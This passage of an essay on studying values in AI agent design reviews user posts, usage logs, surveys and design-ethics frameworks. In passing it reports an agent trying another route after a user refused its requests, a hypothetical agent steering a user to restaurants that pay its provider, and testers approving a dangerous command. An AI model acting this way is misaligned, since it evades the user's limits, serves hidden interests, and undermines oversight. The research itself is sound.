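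A similar problem affects the outcomes, which the model identified in 44,767 posts. Values were met in 76.1% of posts about time saved or lost and 67.7% of posts about how well the task went, but only 29.4% of posts about supervising the agent and 10.7% of posts about risk. Ma and colleagues interpret the supervision figure as a drawback of delegation itself, since it was below half in all six groups. But the instructions defined this outcome with words such as "babysitting", which people rarely use about software unless they resent having to supervise it, so the definition may have favored complaints.

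### Being asked twice

The most useful findings for a designer come from 240 excerpts of posts that one of the researchers read, 20 for each of the two most common outcomes in each value group. People objected when the agent asked for approval of a step they had already approved, or asked somewhere they couldn't answer. They seldom objected to approval requests in general. One user's computer kept requesting permission for things the user had just told the agent to do, and the user thought this meant the setup was faulty. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval boxes never appeared.

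In these posts, users were happier with limits they had set beforehand and records they could read afterwards. One user had a single rule, "nothing sends without a human", and left the rest to the agent. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Yan varied which actions an agent asks about. The posts suggest also varying whether the user has already settled the question.

The large counts show which values come up, but researchers have to return to the text to find conflicts between values, such as this tension between control and convenience. Each post has one value and at most one outcome, so a user who loves what the agent does but hates checking it appears under only one heading.

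### Who is missing from the posts

All the percentages describe posts, not people. Ma and colleagues had no stable record of who wrote what, so 50 comments by one frustrated user count the same as single comments by 50 users. This makes the published intervals too narrow. If each author wrote *m* posts, and *ρ* is the correlation between posts by the same author, an interval should be about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) times as wide. For example, with ten posts per author and a correlation of 0.3 (both invented values), it would be 1.9 times as wide. Even then, the interval for the 17-point gap, currently 16.4 to 17.6, would stay well above zero. A bias in who posts is more serious, because collecting more posts doesn't reduce it.

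The writers were enthusiasts who had installed an unfamiliar agent within months of its release. They reported on themselves, and nobody checked what their agents had done. Some of their accounts may have been advertisements. Two of the excerpts in the study recommend the same product, "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)", in much the same way, one for cutting eight hours of work a week to 45 minutes and the other after three failed attempts to install OpenClaw. Both may be sincere, but a screen for first-person experience would not exclude an advertisement written as a personal story.

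The posts include almost nobody affected by someone else's agent. Ben may not know that software wrote to him, and even if he does, he is unlikely to know its name, so a search for "openclaw" would not find his complaint. If it did, the screening step would probably have removed his post because he wasn't using the agent himself.

Researchers can use public posts to find people to interview. For *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people who build AI companions that can act on their own, researchers searched for public posts describing such companions and invited the writers to interviews. Interviewers can ask about what the posts left out, but this recruitment method misses people who don't post.

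### Approvals and interruptions in usage logs

Usage logs, the records that software keeps of what it and its users do, include people who never post. Most of the published figures come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

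Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the agent may have left before their 750th session. Users also interrupt for reasons other than oversight. When Claude classified the reasons, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help.

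Approval rates are hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This could mean that users don't read the requests, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them and someone who never read them would approve 100%. That difference would be too small to detect among ordinary refusals. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and takes this as a sign of closer attention, but it is also much easier to disagree with a plan than with a routine command.

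Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers work with an agent and swapping one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In Yan's simulation, where unrequested actions were common, people who decided on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. The rarity of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment probably explains part of the difference, since people stop looking for something they almost never see. Anthropic's testers may also have been careless because they weren't protecting their own projects, and the company published the result to support replacing permission requests with an automatic check. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a log of approvals doesn't show that anyone was paying attention.

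### When two sets of logs disagree

Independent researchers can sometimes check a company's figures. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A researcher who counted only interruptions would have missed about nine-tenths of these responses.

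The two studies disagree about whether agents stop to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code does. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. The studies cover different populations and may define a question differently. Until someone applies the same definition to both sets of logs, neither figure is a safe basis for saying how often agents consult their users.

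Logs can reveal a conflict that the user hasn't noticed. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code from these sessions. The scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote practically all the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The agent may not be responsible for the whole gap, because developers may give it different kinds of projects. Interviews would not have produced these figures, since developers who knew about the weaknesses would presumably have fixed them.

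Accident reports leave out the cases where nothing went wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them (28%), the user had let the agent take any action without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. According to Anthropic, 25% of Claude Code sessions begin with permission requests turned off. If the same were true of the agents in the reports, the setting would be only 1.1 times as common in the reports as in ordinary use. Judging how risky the setting is requires a baseline of this kind, though this one can't settle the question because the two figures come from different software.

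### Reasons, diaries and field studies

A log can show that a user approved a message, but not why. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then tried another route. The log would record the refusals and the finished task, but not that the user no longer knew whether the agent was respecting the limits they had set.

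Surveys can explain some of the reasons for users' behavior. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of surveyed developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when their instructions were ambiguous. Developers who had stepped in because the agent misunderstood a task were more likely to want it to ask about ambiguity. This link between past problems and current preferences is hard to find in usage logs.

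Researchers can also watch people at work. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), researchers observed developers using a coding agent on 33 software issues. The developers followed the agent's work as it happened for 84% of their prompts, although the program let them do something else meanwhile. A log would not have shown whether they were watching. But people may monitor an agent more closely when they know a researcher is observing them, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' staged study expected to pay less attention in real life.

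Diaries are less intrusive. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), participants made a short entry every time they used an AI model over four days, noting why they chose it, how satisfied they were and how they felt. They then discussed the entries in interviews. The study covered AI models in general. With agents, a diary could miss much of what matters because it happens while the user is doing something else. Users can't write about a reply they don't know their agent sent. A diary study of agents would need to prompt users after the agent acts as well as after they act themselves.

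Longer studies can show how a conflict between privacy and usefulness develops. *VisionClaw* (2026) describes a trial of an always-on agent in smart glasses. Participants began by asking about the weather and the news. Weeks later, they were getting briefings drawn from their calendars, email and notes, and one had given the agent years of Google and Facebook records. The agent became more useful as it learned more about them, which gave them a reason to share more. In a one-day experiment, participants would have weighed their privacy against the usefulness of an agent that had little information about them.

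Field studies can also include the people an agent contacts. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), two doctoral students organised three real academic events with an agent that emailed possible speakers. Each student had spent at least two hours rehearsing with simulated speakers, and they approved everything the agent did. The deployments lasted 4 to 12 days and involved 27 invitations to speak. Two organisers are too few to show how common a problem is. But the invited speakers were in much the same position as Ben, and researchers running such a study could ask them what they thought of the messages.

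### Which conflicts leave a trace

Usage logs are best at showing conflicts that users act on. If Ana wants less work but also wants a say in what her agent sends, her logs will show her turning approval on, then off again when she tires of it. They can also show her spending more than she planned, or deleting the word "clinic" each time it appears. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025) uses hundreds of millions of interactions with a web browser agent to describe who uses it, how much and for what. Such data can't show which tasks people never hand over, because someone who would never let software write to a friend leaves no record of refusing.

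The log contains almost nothing about Ben's side of the conflict. It records a reply within seconds, an accepted invitation and no correction from Ana, so the exchange looks successful. If Ben later writes to Ana less often, that could have many causes. Ana's sister, whose marriage the agent mentioned, appears in the log only as part of a message.

Neither Ana nor Ben knows about the restaurant commission, so no post or diary would mention it. The provider's records could show whether the agent chooses restaurants that pay a commission more often than equally good ones nearby that don't. But the provider decides who may see the records, and it has little reason to publish that comparison.

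## When a finding shows that an issue matters

Suppose the provider of Ana's agent publishes its records, and they show that the agent favours restaurants that pay a commission. No user has complained about this, whereas people have complained about OpenClaw's running costs in thousands of posts. A team that ranked issues by number of complaints would start with the costs and might never reach the commission. Whether that order is right depends on what it means for an issue to matter.

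### Five senses of "matters"

An issue can matter because many people raise it, people feel strongly about it, the harm is severe or irreversible, the harm falls on people who had no say, or a design change could fix it. An issue can rank high on one of these criteria and low on another.

| Issue | Why it matters | Why it might seem not to matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's running costs | Many users complain | Most lose only modest sums, and they can see the bill |
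| An email the student never previewed | All 20 students called the missing check the riskiest part of the task | A clumsy email rarely does lasting damage |
| A dangerous command that most testers approved | The damage could be permanent | Most testers did not object |
| News of Ana's sister's marriage | She had no say in its disclosure | She may never find out, so she does not complain |
| Repeated requests to approve the same step | Designers could fix it easily | It is mostly an annoyance |

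How often people raise an issue can mislead even about how many people have a problem with it. Ma and colleagues found that OpenClaw users raised autonomy more than any other value, but it was unmet in only 15% of the posts that raised it. Risk was the main outcome in only about 2% of the posts that described an outcome, but one user warned that the software's default settings let anyone who found the computer's internet address take control of the agent. If the warning was correct, that single post was reason enough to change the default settings.

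How strongly people feel about an issue depends partly on what they notice. The students knew that an email had gone out without their approval, while most of Anthropic's testers apparently did not realise that they were approving something dangerous.

Whether designers can fix an issue affects what they should do about it, but not how bad it is. If an issue is severe and no redesign can fix it, they may have to leave the feature out.

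### From an objection to an obligation

Studies often move from what participants said to what designers should do without spelling out the argument. It usually goes something like this:

1. Participants object to something an agent does.
2. What affected people object to counts morally.
3. So designers should treat it as an issue.

The argument holds only if the participants are the affected people or can at least speak reliably for them. The sellers in the camera study could say what they feared for themselves, but they could only guess what would bother a human buyer.

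The second premise is plausible if "counts" means that an objection gives designers a reason to look into the behaviour, though other reasons may outweigh it. People usually know what bothers them, and being treated in a way they object to is bad for them. The premise is much less plausible if "counts" means that an objection settles the matter. There is also often an issue when nobody objects, though teams may assume otherwise.

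People may approve of an agent because they lack information. *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology* (Manders-Huits, 2010) describes a hypothetical system that advises patients with aneurysms (dangerous bulges in a blood vessel). The patients fill in an online questionnaire but do not learn how the system reaches its advice or what other treatments exist. If many of them said in a survey that they feared for their autonomy, designers would have to ask whether they understood the system well enough to judge it. Their approval would deserve at least as much doubt. To test whether missing information explains people's approval, researchers can give them the facts and ask again. For example, they could tell a randomly chosen half of users about the restaurant commission and compare the two groups' views.

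People may also approve because they have stopped expecting anything better. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone has adjusted it to fit poor options. Wheeler and colleagues cite research on chatbot users who disclosed sensitive information, misunderstood how it was used, and resigned themselves to this as "fair game" in exchange for help. Ma and colleagues describe OpenClaw users who kept the agent after repeated failures but gave it less ambitious tasks and no longer counted on it to behave consistently. These users might report greater satisfaction in a survey even though the agent had not improved.

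Designers could use this diagnosis as an excuse to ignore anyone who says they are content. It is fairer to offer people a better option and see whether they would go back. If users who try a reliable agent refuse to return to the old one, their earlier contentment was poor evidence that the old one was good enough.

A third problem is that surveys can hide severe harm to a few people when most are content. If 95 people rate an agent 5 out of 5 and five people rate it 1, the average is still 4.8. A rating of 1 could come from someone irritated by a clumsy message or from someone like Emily, the survivor of partner violence in Guo and colleagues' scenario, if a message revealed to her former partner where she jogs. A survey can also miss the people who are harmed. If an agent seriously harms one person in 1,000, a random sample of 289 people, the size of Wheeler and colleagues' survey, has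 a 75% chance of including none of them (0.999²⁸⁹).

Even if researchers found every such case, they would still have to decide whether many small benefits can outweigh one grave harm, and more survey responses would not settle that question. A utilitarian, who adds up benefits and harms across everyone, might accept the harm if the benefits were large enough, but someone who thinks Emily has a right not to be put in danger would reject it.

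The last case is an objection that rests on prejudice. Suppose an agent schedules home repairs, and many customers complain when it sends a woman. They are sincere and the schedule affects them, but their complaints give the design team no good reason to send only men. The complaints do show that the women may face hostility at work, which is a reason to protect them.

The second premise therefore needs qualifying. Objections count unless they rest on false beliefs or on reasons that deserve no weight, and a lack of objections is reassuring only if the affected people know what is happening and have decent alternatives. The qualified premise is more defensible, but someone has to decide which reasons deserve weight.

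### Moral values and mere wishes

Manders-Huits argues that value sensitive design gives researchers no way to make that decision, because it cannot distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". Her example is a study of web users in which 67% feared security problems and 49% feared privacy problems. The researchers had not substantially defined either term, so it is unclear whether the 67% all meant the same thing by "security", or how their fear compares with that of the 49%.

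Manders-Huits mainly objects that the method risks the naturalistic fallacy, by which she means deriving what ought to be from what is. (Philosophers often call this the is–ought problem and use "naturalistic fallacy" for a narrower mistake about defining "good".) The fact that people hold a value does not show that they should hold it or that designers should promote it. Friedman and colleagues warn against this mistake, but Manders-Huits thinks they make it when they use stakeholders' values as the moral standard for a design.

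The three-step argument above does not commit this fallacy, because its second premise is already a moral claim. Her criticism is strongest as a demand that researchers state and defend that premise. She proposes "Value-Conscious Design", in which a team names its ethical theory, explains whose values it will consider, and includes a "values advocate" who questions its choices. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of such approaches, criticizes an earlier proposal for values advocates by Manders-Huits and a co-author for giving designers a lot of power to decide but little guidance about which values are right.

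In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) agree with much of the criticism and ask what kind of theory would help. General principles, such as the utilitarian rule to maximise welfare, are often too abstract to decide a particular case. Reasoning by analogy from settled cases still requires a principle for judging which similarities matter. Jacobs and Huldtgren therefore favour a mid-level theory, which has a small set of principles, such as respect for autonomy, for a particular field. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often accept the same mid-level principles, which is useful in a mixed design team.

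To apply a principle, the team has to specify who must do what, to whom and when. "Respect privacy" might become "Ana's agent must not pass on health information about anyone without that person's permission". If this rule conflicts with another, such as a duty to warn someone of danger, the team weighs the two. Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people specify and weigh principles differently, so a theory does not remove the need for judgement.

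Jacobs and Huldtgren also let practitioners choose their own ethical theory, so a provider could pick whichever one best excused its commission. They want practitioners to state their principles at the start, which makes it harder to pick a convenient theory after the results come in but doesn't prevent practitioners from starting with a bad one.

Some designers have put the advice into practice. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* draws on the capability approach, which judges people's situation by what they are really able to do and be. A team using this approach can object to a poor option even if users have learned to accept it (an adaptive preference). *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025) takes its values from Catholic Social Teaching, the Church's doctrine on human dignity and the good of society. It identifies seven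 social media design patterns as expressing those values, and the 24 technology researchers and practitioners interviewed generally agreed. This is evidence that designers can turn a moral tradition into interface features. But the interviewees' agreement doesn't show that the tradition is right, and designers from another tradition might choose different patterns.

### Two replies to the critics

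Defenders of value sensitive design deny that it treats every wish as a value. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* says that values are not mere preferences, although preferences still matter in design decisions. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability and asks designers to scrutinise stakeholders' values. These statements rule out settling the matter by a simple vote, but they don't explain how to scrutinise values. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) still criticises value sensitive design for treating every wish as a value.

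Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is one way to decide whether a finding shows that an issue matters. People start with their firmest judgements about particular cases and the principles that seem to explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to keep, and continue until their judgements and principles agree.

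For example, a team might start with the principle that Ana's agent may tell Ben anything Ana would be willing to tell him. If Ana likes to gossip, the agent could then mention her sister's marriage, which seems wrong. If the team instead required permission from everyone the agent mentions, the agent would have to ask Ben before giving a restaurant his name, which seems absurd. A rule requiring permission only for information that could embarrass or endanger someone fits both judgements. User studies add judgements the team would not have thought of, including the sister's.

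Manders-Huits reports that the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven considers this the most practicable method for the ethics of information technology. She finds it unclear and worries about relativism. Two cultures may both value dignity, but people in one may take it to require equal treatment while people in the other use it to keep women in a lower position. Each group could make its judgements and principles consistent with each other. The method works better if the people it would disadvantage take part, but even then they may not agree.

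Another reply is that researchers should treat participants' reasons, as well as their votes, as evidence. Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted little or no automation to choose from a list of reasons, which included the consequences of mistakes, the use of personal data, and enjoyment of the task. People who want no automation for different reasons may need different responses. A more accurate agent might satisfy someone who fears mistakes, but it would not satisfy someone who likes writing to friends. The researchers did not ask for reasons from those who chose "a moderate amount", which was about a quarter of the answers.

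A reason can also be good when only one person gives it. One OpenClaw user wrote that the agent was supposed to free up time, but time seemed to be "decreasing by the day", and asked what the point of building things was once it became easy. Ma and colleagues say that a single post is not conclusive, but they treat it as a limit on the benefit other users describe. Counting the hours saved would miss this person's worry.

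The appeal to reasons is the more useful reply for researchers because other people can examine a reason. They can check whether the facts behind it are true and whether it would still seem fair if the roles were reversed. The customers' objection to women doing repairs would probably fail the second test. Ben's complaint that Ana never read his message would pass, since Ana might well feel the same if he had software answer her. Manders-Huits also wants stakeholders to deliberate instead of just answering surveys, so she and her opponents disagree less on this point than it seems.

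But this approach favours people who explain themselves well. Participants may also invent respectable reasons for objections that have other causes, and an interviewer who only asks them why they object may not discover those causes.

### Experiments on moral judgements

Experiments can reveal some of those causes. The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld has proposed an experimental philosophy of technology, which combines controlled experiments with philosophical argument. Its negative programme tests the intuitions and assumptions behind claims about technology to debunk or vindicate them, while its positive programme uses experiments more broadly to advance debates.

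The negative programme relies on an argument with this form:

1. A certain factor is the main influence on a moral judgement.
2. That factor is unreliable or morally irrelevant.
3. So the judgement is unjustified.

The first premise is empirical and the second is moral. Kraaijeveld gives the example of people whose views about blame for a self-driving car crash depend on the manufacturer's country of origin. If the influence is reliable and relevant, the argument instead vindicates the judgement, or at least does not undermine it.

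In Chang and colleagues' pilot, older adults with memory problems were more open to a "bot" than to an "agent". If the noun alone made the difference, neither their acceptance nor their rejection was a safe guide to whether the help was appropriate. An experiment would have to assign the nouns at random and check that "agent" did not lead people to imagine a more powerful machine. If it did, people might be responding to the machine's imagined power, which is relevant, and not just to the noun.

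In the positive programme, researchers first describe what lay people and experts think about a technology and what influences their judgements, then use the results to support normative claims about what should be done. Much of the research on agents is already descriptive. Guo and colleagues, for instance, varied whether a person or an AI passed on private information. To reach a normative conclusion, they would also have to argue that this difference should matter, perhaps because nobody checks an automatic message.

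This approach needs less moral theory than Jacobs and Huldtgren ask for, since people with very different theories can agree that a manufacturer's nationality is irrelevant to blame. Its result is also narrower. Debunking someone's reason for a judgement doesn't show that the judgement is false, because there may be a better reason for it.

Inferring what is true from what people think requires particular care when the subject is responsibility. Some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm that nobody could have predicted or controlled, so nobody is responsible. Kraaijeveld suggests testing whether people have trouble assigning responsibility in such cases. If they don't, he thinks the gap may be less of a social threat than philosophers fear. He may be right about the social threat, but people can be quick to blame someone who doesn't deserve it, so finding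 it easy to assign responsibility doesn't show that anyone is responsible.

### Design as experimental ethics

*Technology design as experimental ethics* (Verbeek, 2013) argues that technologies help shape how people act and what they see as right, an influence Verbeek calls "mediation". This challenges the assumption, made so far in this argument, that people's values stay fixed while researchers study them. It also means, for Verbeek, that ethicists can't stand outside technology and decide what to allow. He wants them to move from "assessing" technologies to "accompanying" their development and use, though he still allows that some technologies deserve rejection.

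Verbeek asks designers to do this in three ways. They should anticipate a technology's mediations, assess them, and deliberately design them. To anticipate them, designers consider whether an influence is physical, cognitive or contextual, and whether it affects individuals or social practices. They also consider how strong and how visible it is:

| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Coercive, such as a speed bump | Decisive, such as a building without a lift |
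| Weak | Persuasive, such as a seat-belt warning | Seductive, such as a coffee machine placed to encourage conversation |

They then assess the intended and unintended effects, the form of the influence, and the eventual outcomes. The profit dial in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiment shows why unintended effects matter. A company might add such a dial for convenience and find that it makes customers less honest.

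Verbeek's own example is a system for people with a serious lung disease. Sensors monitor their condition and activity, and a website advises them how much to exercise. An ordinary assessment might cover safety and invasiveness. Verbeek also asks whether constant monitoring would lead patients to see their whole lives in medical terms, whether they would be blamed when something went wrong, and how their relationship with their nurses would change. Designers could respond by limiting patients to two checks of their condition a day and requiring regular visits to a nurse or doctor.

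Verbeek calls design "experimental" because designers can't know in advance how a technology will change people's lives. He does not mean a randomised experiment or one with a comparison group. Designers who anticipate and assess the effects at least conduct the experiment responsibly.

This affects how to interpret what people say about agents over time. If everyone starts using an agent like Ana's, Ben may stop expecting his friends to read his messages. A researcher who interviewed him in five years might hear no complaint. His idea of friendship might have changed in a way he is happy with, or he might have lowered his expectations because nobody writes back in person any more. Verbeek's framework would lead the researcher to ask how the change came about and whether things could be different, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the change is good. In the lung example, Verbeek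 calls the effect that designers might prevent "unwanted" medicalisation, but some patients may want to check their condition ten times a day.

### Whose views the evidence contains

Even a well-reasoned argument from objections to obligations can reach the wrong conclusion if researchers have heard from only some of the affected people. Much of the evidence on agents comes from American online panels, technology workers, and people who post on Reddit. Each group differs from the public in its own way, so combining them doesn't produce a balanced sample.

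Wheeler and colleagues recruited people first through their own networks and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Fewer than one in ten respondents were 55 or older. All participants in the camera study and in Cheng and colleagues' staged study worked for technology companies. Chang and colleagues' study is an exception, since its participants were older adults, mostly recruited in low-income areas.

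Many studies also accept only people who already use the technology. The screening form for *Babysitting AI Agents* asked applicants how often they used agents and gave the programming tools Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex as examples. Recruiting users makes sense for a study of how agents fail their users, but people who tried an agent and stopped using it, or refused to try one, may have the strongest objections.

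Researchers can partly correct for age by giving more weight to the older people who did respond. They can't do this for people who are absent from the sample, because there are no answers to weight. Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If a share *u* of the population is ineligible for a survey, and a share *x* of eligible people give a certain answer, the share of the whole population who would give it lies somewhere between

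(1 − *u*)*x* and (1 − *u*)*x* + *u*.

In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, 16% of answers rejected any automation of the task. The survey excluded people who had never used AI. If they made up 30% of American adults (an invented figure), the share of such answers among all adults could be anywhere from 11% to 41%, even if the survey represented everyone else perfectly.

The evidence from outside the United States is hard to compare with the American results. The dating-app users in Leshchikova and colleagues' study answered mostly in Russian, and no American sample answered the same questions, so the users' reluctance to talk to someone else's agent could reflect their culture or just the subject of dating. A proper comparison would use the same scenarios in several countries, after open interviews in each to check what people there mean by "privacy" or "dignity".

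How representative a sample needs to be depends on in what sense the issue is supposed to matter. Researchers need a sample that resembles the population if they want to claim that most people object to something. If they want to find a good reason against it, they need people in varied positions, though a single participant may be enough to supply the reason. If they want to learn about harm to people with no say, they have to seek out those people and ask how agents affect them, not just how they use agents.

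## Turning findings into design requirements

Suppose the team behind Ana's agent has interviewed Ana, Ben and Ana's sister and settled on the rule that the agent needs a person's permission to pass on information that could embarrass or endanger that person. An engineer can't build this yet, because the rule is too general for the software to decide whether to send a particular sentence to a particular person, or for a tester to check whether it decided correctly.

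### From a value to a rule about asking

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes two steps for turning a value into a design requirement. Designers first conceptualise the value, defining it largely independently of the product. They then specify what it means for that product. A values hierarchy sets out the result on three levels: values, then norms that state what respecting a value involves in this setting, then design requirements that engineers can implement.

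Van de Poel uses the example of a health app to distinguish three conceptions of privacy. Each would lead to a different agent for Ana.

| What privacy means | What Ana's agent would have to do |
|---|---|
| Secrecy: other people do not know | Read as little of her calendar as possible and soon delete what it has read |
| Control: the person decides who learns what | Let Ana choose, and later change, what each contact may learn |
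| Contextual integrity: information goes only where it fits the setting | Follow norms about who usually hears what, such as health news for family but not for colleagues |

Secrecy would serve Ana badly, because an agent that can't see the clinic appointment may accept dinner on Thursday. Control would suit her better, but she would have to decide in advance what each of her contacts may learn. Contextual integrity fits her concern most closely, since she may want her sister to hear about the clinic but not Ben. A team that chose it might write this hierarchy:

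| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Privacy, understood as contextual integrity |
| Norm | The agent gives out information about a person's health, relationships, money or whereabouts only where that person would expect it to go |
| Requirement 1 | The agent checks every outgoing message for these four kinds of information |
| Requirement 2 | If it finds any, it removes the detail, provided the message still does its job |
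| Requirement 3 | If the message needs a detail about Ana, the agent shows her the sentence and the recipient's name and waits for her approval, unless she has already approved that detail for that recipient |
| Requirement 4 | If the message needs a detail about anyone else, the agent does not send it and leaves Ana to write it herself |

In Ben's case, requirement 2 changes "Ana has a clinic appointment on Thursday" to "Ana can't make Thursday", so the agent doesn't need to ask anything. The exception in requirement 3 is for people like the OpenClaw users in Ma and colleagues' study, who resented approving the same step twice. Requirement 4 is needed because Ana can't give permission for her sister.

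Testers could put a clinic appointment in a test account's calendar, send the agent 300 invitations that clash with it, and count the replies that mention the clinic. Even if none did, the true rate could be as high as 1%, because an agent that mentions the clinic in 1% of its replies would get through about one such test in 20 without mentioning it (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team would still have to decide what rate it can accept.

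Aizenberg and van den Hoven point out that no line of a hierarchy follows logically from the line above it. In their example, privacy leads to informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure, and informed consent leads to a system that processes people's data only if they opt in. Someone could care about privacy and dispute each of these steps. Designers adopt a lower line "for the sake of" a higher one, which can mean that the lower line is a means to the higher one, contributes to it, makes it possible or removes an obstacle to it. Writing down the reason for each step helps expose problems. For instance, a record of Ana's past approvals makes requirement 3 possible, but it also lists sensitive facts and the people who know them, so it needs its own protection.

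Designers can also work upwards from an existing feature by asking what it is for. If Ana's agent ranks partner restaurants first, the feature is there to earn the provider income, which would not appear on a list of users' values. People can agree on a requirement without agreeing on the values behind it. Ana may want requirement 4 for her sister's sake, while the provider wants to avoid complaints. Van de Poel uses Rawls's term "overlapping consensus" for such agreement.

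### Value dams and flows

Stakeholders often want different settings, and designers can use value dams and flows to narrow the options. In Chen and Zhu's summary of the method, designers remove an option if a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to it (a dam) and accept one if a certain portion react favourably (a flow).

Suppose a team asks 150 users of email agents and 50 people who receive the agents' messages about three approval settings.

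| Setting (invented data) | Users who strongly object | Recipients who strongly object | Everyone who strongly objects | Everyone who welcomes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every message | 24 (16%) | 1 (2%) | 12.5% | 30% |
| Ask when the agent detects a risk | 6 (4%) | 10 (20%) | 8% | 45% |
| Never ask, but keep a log | 30 (20%) | 20 (40%) | 25% | 55% |

Researchers have used thresholds of roughly 7% to 10% for a dam, but this is a rule of thumb, and the right figure is still an open question. A 10% threshold leaves only the agent that asks when it detects risk, and a 5% threshold rules out all three designs. A 30% threshold allows all three, and the team would then choose the agent that never asks because the most people welcome it, although it also has the most strong objectors.

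The result also depends on the mix of respondents, which in this sample is three users for every recipient. If the team gave the two groups equal weight, strong objections to asking at detected risk would rise to 12%, and those to asking every time would fall to 9%. At the 10% threshold, the team would then choose to ask every time. Chance could also change the result, since the 95% interval around 8% of 200 people runs from about 5% to 13%.

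Setting the threshold is therefore a moral choice about how many people may strongly object before their objections outweigh what everyone else gains. Deciding whom to count is also a moral choice. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) says that value sensitive design leaves researchers to decide which stakeholders take priority, and that unchecked intuitions about whom to include have caused severe harm, often to already marginalised people. Fahri Yetim of the University of Siegen criticises the method because it lacks explicit procedures for identifying stakeholders and justifying trade-offs. A team can at least set its threshold and weights before it sees the answers, and publish its reasons.

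A percentage also doesn't show how severe the harm is or why people object. Customers who object to a woman doing their repairs could easily make up 7% of a sample, but people in Emily's position never will. I would use dams only for objections whose reasons the team has examined, and deal with severe harms separately, however few people raise them.

A team can sometimes offer several options instead of choosing one. In one project, 11 patients with pacemakers or implanted defibrillators judged eight ways of protecting the devices from unauthorised access. At least one patient disliked each of seven options, and only three patients liked the eighth. The researchers therefore put together a set of three options, which gave nine of the 11 patients at least one they liked. This works well when the person who chooses also lives with the result, but Ana's approval setting also affects Ben, who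 has no say in it.

### Tested and untested redesigns

The studies of agents suggest several redesigns, but a finding that people have a problem is not evidence that a particular redesign solves it.

| Redesign | Finding behind it | Evidence on the redesign itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only at detected risk | People worry about leaks and tire of constant requests | Tested in randomised experiments with simulated tasks |
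| Ask recipients for consent | Dating-app users were less willing to answer an agent than to send one | Suggested by surveys that did not test a consent step |
| Explicit rules instead of a profit goal | People cheated more when they could set a vague goal | Tested in the die-roll experiments, for stakes of a few cents |
| Spending caps | OpenClaw users got bills for work they had not asked for | Suggested by users' posts, without a controlled comparison |
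| Visible logs | OpenClaw users liked to review what the agent had done | Suggested by users' posts, without a controlled comparison |
| Checking whether old permissions still apply | A temporary workaround can become routine | Proposed in a position paper |

An agent that asks the user only when it detects a risk depends on the accuracy of its detector. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 99.1% of the detector's warnings were correct, but it caught only 83.8% of the messages that contained sensitive information, missing 61. Participants who experienced a missed warning trusted the agent 0.58 points less on a seven-point scale. The researchers also tested other models as detectors, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model that could run on a user's own device. It caught 95.8% of the sensitive messages, but only 89.6% of its warnings were correct.

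Those rates would mean about 16 missed leaks in the same 2,250 messages instead of 61, and about 42 false alarms instead of three. That seems worthwhile when about one message in six is sensitive, as in the experiment. But if only one in 100 ordinary messages were sensitive and the error rates stayed the same, about 70% of the detector's warnings would be false, and Ana might soon stop reading them.

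Asking recipients for consent is awkward because the request is itself a message from an agent. Ana's agent could ask Ben whether he wants to arrange the dinner with it or would rather wait for Ana to write. A test would have to count people who ignore the question as well as those who refuse, since silence isn't consent. The redesign also does little for Ana's sister, who might be upset just to be asked whether the agent may tell Ben about her marriage.

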